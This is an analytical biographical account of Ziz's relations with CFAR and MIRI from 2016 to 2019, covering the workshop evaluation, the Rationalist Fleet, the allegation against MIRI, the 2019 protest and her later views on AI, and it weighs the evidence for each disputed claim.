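Ziz and Person A disagreed most deeply about whether people should let others change their values. In a long conversation, Person A argued that people had to be somewhat willing to do this to avoid doing more harm than good. Person A based this on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's account of how agents who reason alike can cooperate without enforcement, and thought that people instinctively follow a rough version of it. Ziz asked Person A to imagine a world where everyone else valued some alien property instead of sentience and planned to wipe out all sentient beings for its sake. Person A said they would come to value that property somewhat, in return for the others coming to value what Person A valued. Ziz said that for her this would be "conspiring with a foreign power" against parts of her own mind.

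Person A's bargain is a sensible way to settle quarrels between colleagues, but it is poorly suited to Ziz's main concern, because animals have no part in the bargaining and any concession she made would harm them.

Circling, the last of the exercises, trains something close to what Person A wanted. People sit in a circle and say how they feel in the moment about relating to one another. Person C led Ziz's group of about five, and the others kept saying how much they cared about each other. Ziz thought this was nonsense, because in a week most of them would never speak to each other again. She said social interactions were transactions at best. Person C answered with feeling that they did care about her, and she believed it without knowing why.

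Afterwards, Person A eagerly asked Ziz whether she had noticed anything. She said no, then remembered the exchange with Person C and described it, and Person A seemed very happy. They said she would probably not be net negative if she took a long course of circling, preferably one lasting ten weekends.

In the first row of the table, the total becomes positive only if the chance of disaster falls from 5 percent to below 0.8 percent. A course of circling would have to remove more than four-fifths of the danger, and the only evidence Ziz reports for such an effect is one moment in one exercise. Person A also had days of conversation to go on. If Person A feared that she felt no tie to the community and would one day turn on it, prescribing practice in forming ties made sense.

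Ziz agreed and began applying for a shorter course. Person A said she would probably be net positive with this one too. Ziz felt a weight settle back on her shoulders. Person A suggested that she take a year or so off and transition, but she refused because she expected startup investors to discriminate against her. In the closing circle, where participants thanked one another, she sincerely thanked Person A without saying exactly what for.

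## The break with CFAR and MIRI, 2017 to 2019

Ziz left WAISS grateful to Salamon. A year later, at CFAR's 2017 alumni reunion, they were still on good enough terms for Salamon to let her tell a few carefully chosen people what Person A had said at the workshop, and who had said it. A commenter under *Net Negative* claims to have heard Salamon give this permission and to have been one of the people Ziz told. In her comments there, written after the break, Ziz refers to Salamon by name.

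### The Rationalist Fleet

In the same year, Ziz began recruiting for what she called the Rationalist Fleet. Bay Area rents were high and she struggled to keep a job. Her parents had cut her off financially and she had applied for unemployment benefits, according to Beam's *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then the Killings Started* (2025). She proposed that members of the community live on boats, which would save them rent and bring together people who wanted to save the world.

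The group started with sailboats at the Berkeley Marina. They then bought a tugboat built around the time of the Second World War and took it from Alaska to Pillar Point Harbor, south of San Francisco. They struggled with its upkeep and eventually abandoned it.

*The Zizians*, the text of the anonymous website zizians.info, explains that the plan was meant to free people from paying rent so that they could spend their time studying and still have access to the Bay Area's network. The text is a hostile source, written to warn people against joining Ziz, but its description here is neutral and agrees with Beam's.

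People who earn to give donate part of their salary to fund someone else's research. The Fleet would have freed up research time directly, by lowering researchers' living costs. In a hypothetical case, ten people who each saved $1,200 a month would save $144,000 a year between them. However, an old tug needs fuel, a berth and constant repairs, and a crew that cannot pay for the repairs has to spend the time the plan was supposed to free on doing them. The site's author thinks that the Fleet's troubles and life in the Bay Area wore Ziz down, and that her posts became steadily more bitter.

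### The fellowship and the end of her invitations

Ziz also applied for a fellowship in AI safety, probably the 2018 AI Summer Fellows Program, which CFAR ran with MIRI for potential researchers. According to local press reports from early 2025, Salamon tried to keep Ziz out because of her strange beliefs and her behaviour at earlier events, but a committee overruled Salamon. More CFAR staff then raised concerns, and CFAR stopped inviting Ziz to its events.

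One of these beliefs was that each half of the brain is a person with its own values and gender. As *The Zizians* describes the theory, each half has a "core" that makes its choices and never changes. About 5 percent of people are "single good", with one good core. The "double good" have two, and only they can act fully out of concern for others. The site puts the double good at 0.25 percent of the population, apparently by multiplying 5 percent by 5 percent. That is a mistake, because if 5 percent of people have exactly one good core and the two halves are independent, each core has about a 2.6 percent chance of being good, and only about one person in 1,500 has two good cores.

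The description comes from an opponent, but Ziz uses both terms in her comments, and her phrase "other double goods" implies that she counts herself among them. In 2016, she had offered to let three people, whose judgement she thought might be better than hers, decide by vote whether she should leave the field, but someone who believed the later theory would think hardly anyone was fit to judge her.

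Salamon gave Beam a more personal explanation, saying her impression was that Ziz wanted to feel special but found herself among many other talented young people. Salamon said Ziz and her friends had come in order to be "main characters", and when they found that they weren't, they decided to be anyway. This is a guess about motives from someone Ziz had accused, and it doesn't address the accusations.

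The interview does support part of Ziz's story. Salamon remembers long walks in 2016 on which Ziz agonised over whether her efforts on AI would help or backfire, the central subject of *Net Negative*. The accounts differ on when the two met. Beam dates their meeting to the 2016 workshop, and Futurism's *Dark Beginnings*, which retells the interview, places it soon after Ziz moved to the Bay Area. Ziz recalls Salamon's career advice from 2012 and her help at an earlier CFAR workshop. Salamon may have forgotten one newcomer among many, or the journalists may have shortened the story.

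### The allegation against MIRI

By spring 2019, Ziz was trying to tell others in the community about wrongdoing she believed its leaders had hidden, and she says one of them silenced her. She then published her accusations on Sinceriously. The most serious, which is unproven, was that MIRI had paid to cover up sexual misconduct.

It goes back to an anonymous website that Ziz knew of in 2016, when she was almost sure it was false. She writes that several people who were involved, or who knew those involved, later told her it was true. When a commenter asked for the bare facts, she replied that "accounts conflict" and that they came from people untrustworthy to varying degrees. She added that she had now published everything of note she had.

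Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, gave a different account in a comment there. He said a former MIRI employee was responsible for the website, probably because of a dispute about getting a job back. As far as he could piece together from talking to people, MIRI paid the accuser nothing, and both sides ended the dispute by signing a nondisclosure agreement. He thought the website's most serious claims were made up, though not every sentence on it was false. His account is also second-hand, but he had asked people at MIRI.

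Habryka was confident that the accuser did not gain money overall from the affair. Another commenter pointed out that this would still be true if MIRI had paid something, but less than the accuser had spent. Habryka replied that he didn't know. So part of the disagreement may be over what "payout" means.

The difference matters to people who care about decision theory, because a policy on blackmail affects who tries it next. Suppose an accuser spends $100,000 on lawyers and receives $60,000. Although that accuser loses $40,000, the next one knows that the target pays, and will make $40,000 if a cheaper lawyer can get the same sum for $20,000. The safer policy is never to pay, and MIRI's writers had done much to popularise the reasoning behind it. A payment would therefore have looked to Ziz like hypocrisy as well as concealment. It would not show that the misconduct happened, though, because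 organisations also settle false claims.

MIRI's silence is also weak evidence. One LessWrong reader admitted taking it as a sign of guilt before learning of the agreement. Such agreements often forbid the parties even to mention them, so MIRI would probably have been silent whether or not it was guilty.

### The evaluation as a screen

Once Ziz believed the allegation, she reinterpreted the 2016 workshop. She had been willing to give up her place in the field for the good of the world if Salamon told her to. She now thought Salamon had tried to exploit that willingness to remove a potential whistleblower before there was anything to report.

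Ziz's main evidence is one exchange at the workshop. She asked how large a drama Salamon feared, and gave the anonymous website as an example. Salamon confirmed that she meant something like that. Ziz said she was 95 or 98 percent sure the site was false, and Salamon asked, in a very cautious voice, what if it wasn't. Ziz replied that she would report the wrongdoing and would not help to hide it. She later took Salamon's question as a confession.

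A critic on a community chat server, whom Ziz quotes at length in *Net Negative*, found this implausible. The critic argued that if Salamon had worked hard to hide something, she would hardly have hinted at it to a person she thought unstable and likely to cause drama, and that a harmless old scandal would have been a safer way to test Ziz's reaction. The critic also pointed out that no known trial or conviction had followed in five years, and that MIRI had published research and attracted more funding instead of collapsing as the website had predicted. The critic concluded that Salamon had probably been bluffing and that Ziz had been too sure she could see through a bluff.

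Ziz answered that the critic was treating Salamon as a rational planner who really cared whether Ziz was net negative. In her view, Salamon had mostly enjoyed having power over her. She also said Salamon could rely on "betrayal blindness", the psychologist Jennifer Freyd's term for how people often fail to notice wrongdoing by someone they depend on, because noticing would endanger the bond. Children may do this with an abusive parent. Many people had seen MIRI as the best hope for the world's survival, so they had a strong motive not to notice. As for the lack of trials, she said that police often do not investigate.

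Her own estimates can be used to weigh the question. Before Salamon asked it, Ziz gave the website at most a 5 percent chance of being true. Suppose Salamon was certain to ask if the site was true and had a 50 percent chance of asking if it was false, since she was worried about scandals and wanted to know how Ziz would behave in one. The probability should then rise to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.10

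or about 10 percent. Ziz says this was as far as she went aloud, though privately she moved further, but not past 50 percent. To justify 50 percent, the question and the tone of voice together would have to be 19 times as likely if the site was true as if it was false. One person's memory of a tone of voice is not usually that informative.

Other facts count against the screening theory. Ziz herself proposed the evaluation and brought up the website. Her answer marked her as someone who would report wrongdoing, yet Salamon afterwards said she would probably not be net negative if she took a course of circling, and the next year gave her more freedom to talk. Ziz noticed some of this, and writes that Salamon seemed to be "driving at half speed", torn between getting rid of her and confiding in her. That is possible, but if the theory fits whether Salamon expels her or keeps her, neither outcome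 is much evidence for it.

Salamon's later attempt to keep her out of the fellowship fits the theory better, but it fits CFAR's explanation just as well. The committee's decision also shows that Salamon did not control admissions.

Ziz's comments also suggest an explanation that doesn't involve a plot. She compares her story to an old tale that philosophers use as a puzzle in decision theory, in which a man meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death had expected to meet him all along. Ziz writes that Salamon's fear of her becoming an enemy helped make her one. She attributes the fear to a guilty conscience, but it could have had the same effect if Salamon had done nothing wrong. Someone who learns that others see her as a likely danger has less reason to be loyal to them, and Ziz had threatened during the workshop to retaliate publicly.

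### Discrimination against trans people

Ziz separately accused Salamon, others and much of the community of discriminating against trans people. She does not argue the case in *Net Negative*, but promises to give her reasons in a later post. She says that what she had sensed in Salamon was not the "blatantly obvious discrimination" that finally convinced her, so the memoir leaves out what she considers her strongest evidence.

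Ziz thought Salamon's questioning in 2016 treated her as a deluded man. The questioning sounds intrusive, but Salamon also encouraged her to take time off to transition. At the workshop, Ziz threatened to accuse Salamon of prejudice, then wondered whether she had just threatened a false accusation. Ziz may well have learned more by 2019, but her doubt at the time is a reason for caution about the accusation as it applies to the workshop.

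Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer who is trans and nonbinary, told Beam about a dispute on Discord in which Ziz's friends insisted on usernames made of symbols. When moderators objected, the friends called it transphobia, arguing that trans people are "illegible" and that the symbols expressed this. Brennan's story suggests that the group sometimes alleged transphobia with little basis, but it concerns a chat server and doesn't rebut the charge against CFAR.

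Brennan also says the group believed trans women have a kind of mind especially suited to AI safety research. People who believed this would see discrimination against trans women as a danger to the whole world as well as an injustice to them, which may help explain why the group fought over it so hard.

### Secrecy and animals

Ziz came to hate the community's confidentiality agreements. She writes that they often protect petty interests and "interfere recursively" with explaining why one believes anything. If Alice relies on a secret from Bob, she can't give her reasons to Carol, and Carol can't give hers to anyone who relies on her. After a few steps, a whole group may hold a belief that nobody is free to justify. This is a good objection in a community that values open reasoning. Habryka made a similar complaint about MIRI's nondisclosure agreement, which he called a dumb choice because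 it made the facts hard to clear up.

The usual defence of confidentiality is that people won't share risky or embarrassing thoughts without it. Ziz had benefited from confidentiality herself when she asked Salamon for extra secrecy before describing her startup idea. In the memoir she still hides the identities of Person B and Person C, against whom she says she has no grievance.

Her oldest objection was to the community's indifference to animals, and the protesters included it in the flyer they prepared for CFAR's alumni. *The Zizians* reproduces a passage whose argument does not depend on any of the accusations. In it, the protesters dispute the idea that the future holds only extinction or utopia, and ask what would prevent "an evil/unjust singleton". They reject the answer that nobody will have a motive to prey on others once scarcity ends, and write that "indifference is not enough".

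Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal offers a possible reply, since an AI built to that plan might find that better-informed people would want to protect animals. That depends on how human values develop, and Ziz did not trust them to develop that way. *The Zizians* says that her circle saw MIRI's efforts to work out human values as an evasion, because they thought the right answer was simple and already known. This disagreement is about ethics, so no inquiry into CFAR's or MIRI's conduct could settle it.

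### The protest of November 2019

In November 2019, Ziz and three associates went to a retreat centre in Sonoma County where CFAR was about to hold an alumni reunion. At least two of them, including Ziz, wore robes and Guy Fawkes masks. Their flyers said that CFAR and MIRI had "betrayed us", according to Beam. Children were at the centre for a separate event. Someone wrongly told the police that the protesters had a gun, and officers arrived with a SWAT team and a helicopter.

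*The Zizians* counts five protesters and says police released the fifth without charge. Other accounts count four and say police mistook a maintenance worker for a fifth protester with a hatchet. The fifth protester in *The Zizians* was probably this worker.

The arrests brought charges that included trespassing and resisting arrest. A sheriff's lieutenant told Beam that the protesters answered questions with strange noises, almost like speaking in tongues. *The Zizians* links their conduct to their reading of functional decision theory, a theory by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. On this theory, an agent chooses a general policy, knowing that others may predict it and act accordingly. Suppose a threat costs C to make and gains G if the victim gives in, which happens with probability p. Making the threat pays only if

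p × G > C

A bully has no reason to threaten a victim who they know will never give in. According to the site, Ziz's circle concluded that one should never surrender.

The conclusion holds only if the other side knows the victim's policy and acts on that calculation, and neither condition was met here. Police officers who have heard a report of a gun know nothing of the protesters' policy and would not leave even if they did. The site's explanation of why the protesters behaved as they did is explicitly speculative.

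The protesters accused CFAR staff of deliberately making a false report to the police, and sued Sonoma County for wrongful arrest, excessive force, withholding medication and mocking them for being transgender. A court dismissed the suit. Ziz had an outstanding California warrant by early 2023. In 2026, one of the four protesters pleaded no contest to misdemeanour charges.

The protest completed the break. Some organisers hired security guards to keep Ziz and her friends out of events, and the website zizians.info appeared, using the name the press later adopted for the group. Beam writes that LessWrong barred Ziz. Habryka remembers only a three-month ban on some of the group, for repeatedly posting in a public question session with CFAR, but says he would probably ban them again.

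### What she still believed about AI

Ziz stopped funding MIRI and CFAR and no longer thought they did any good, but she kept their ideas. In a comment under *Net Negative*, she writes that saving the world is still her main purpose and that her beliefs about friendly AI remain "very similar" to what they taught her. She had also come to think it "poisonous" to work on the problem by giving money to a Bay Area nonprofit, which had been roughly her plan in 2012.

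In effect, she now judged that the organisations did more harm than good. According to Beam, others in the community had begun to suspect the same around 2019, but for a different reason. They felt that MIRI and CFAR had brought dangerous AI closer by encouraging so many talented people to work on AI.

Ziz answered that she could be trusted where they could not. She asked who else near AI risk even claimed to be purely good, and said she had shown she meant it by staking everything else on it. This is evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong about what is good or how to achieve it. At WAISS, after hearing the story about Shane Legg, she had feared making this mistake herself.
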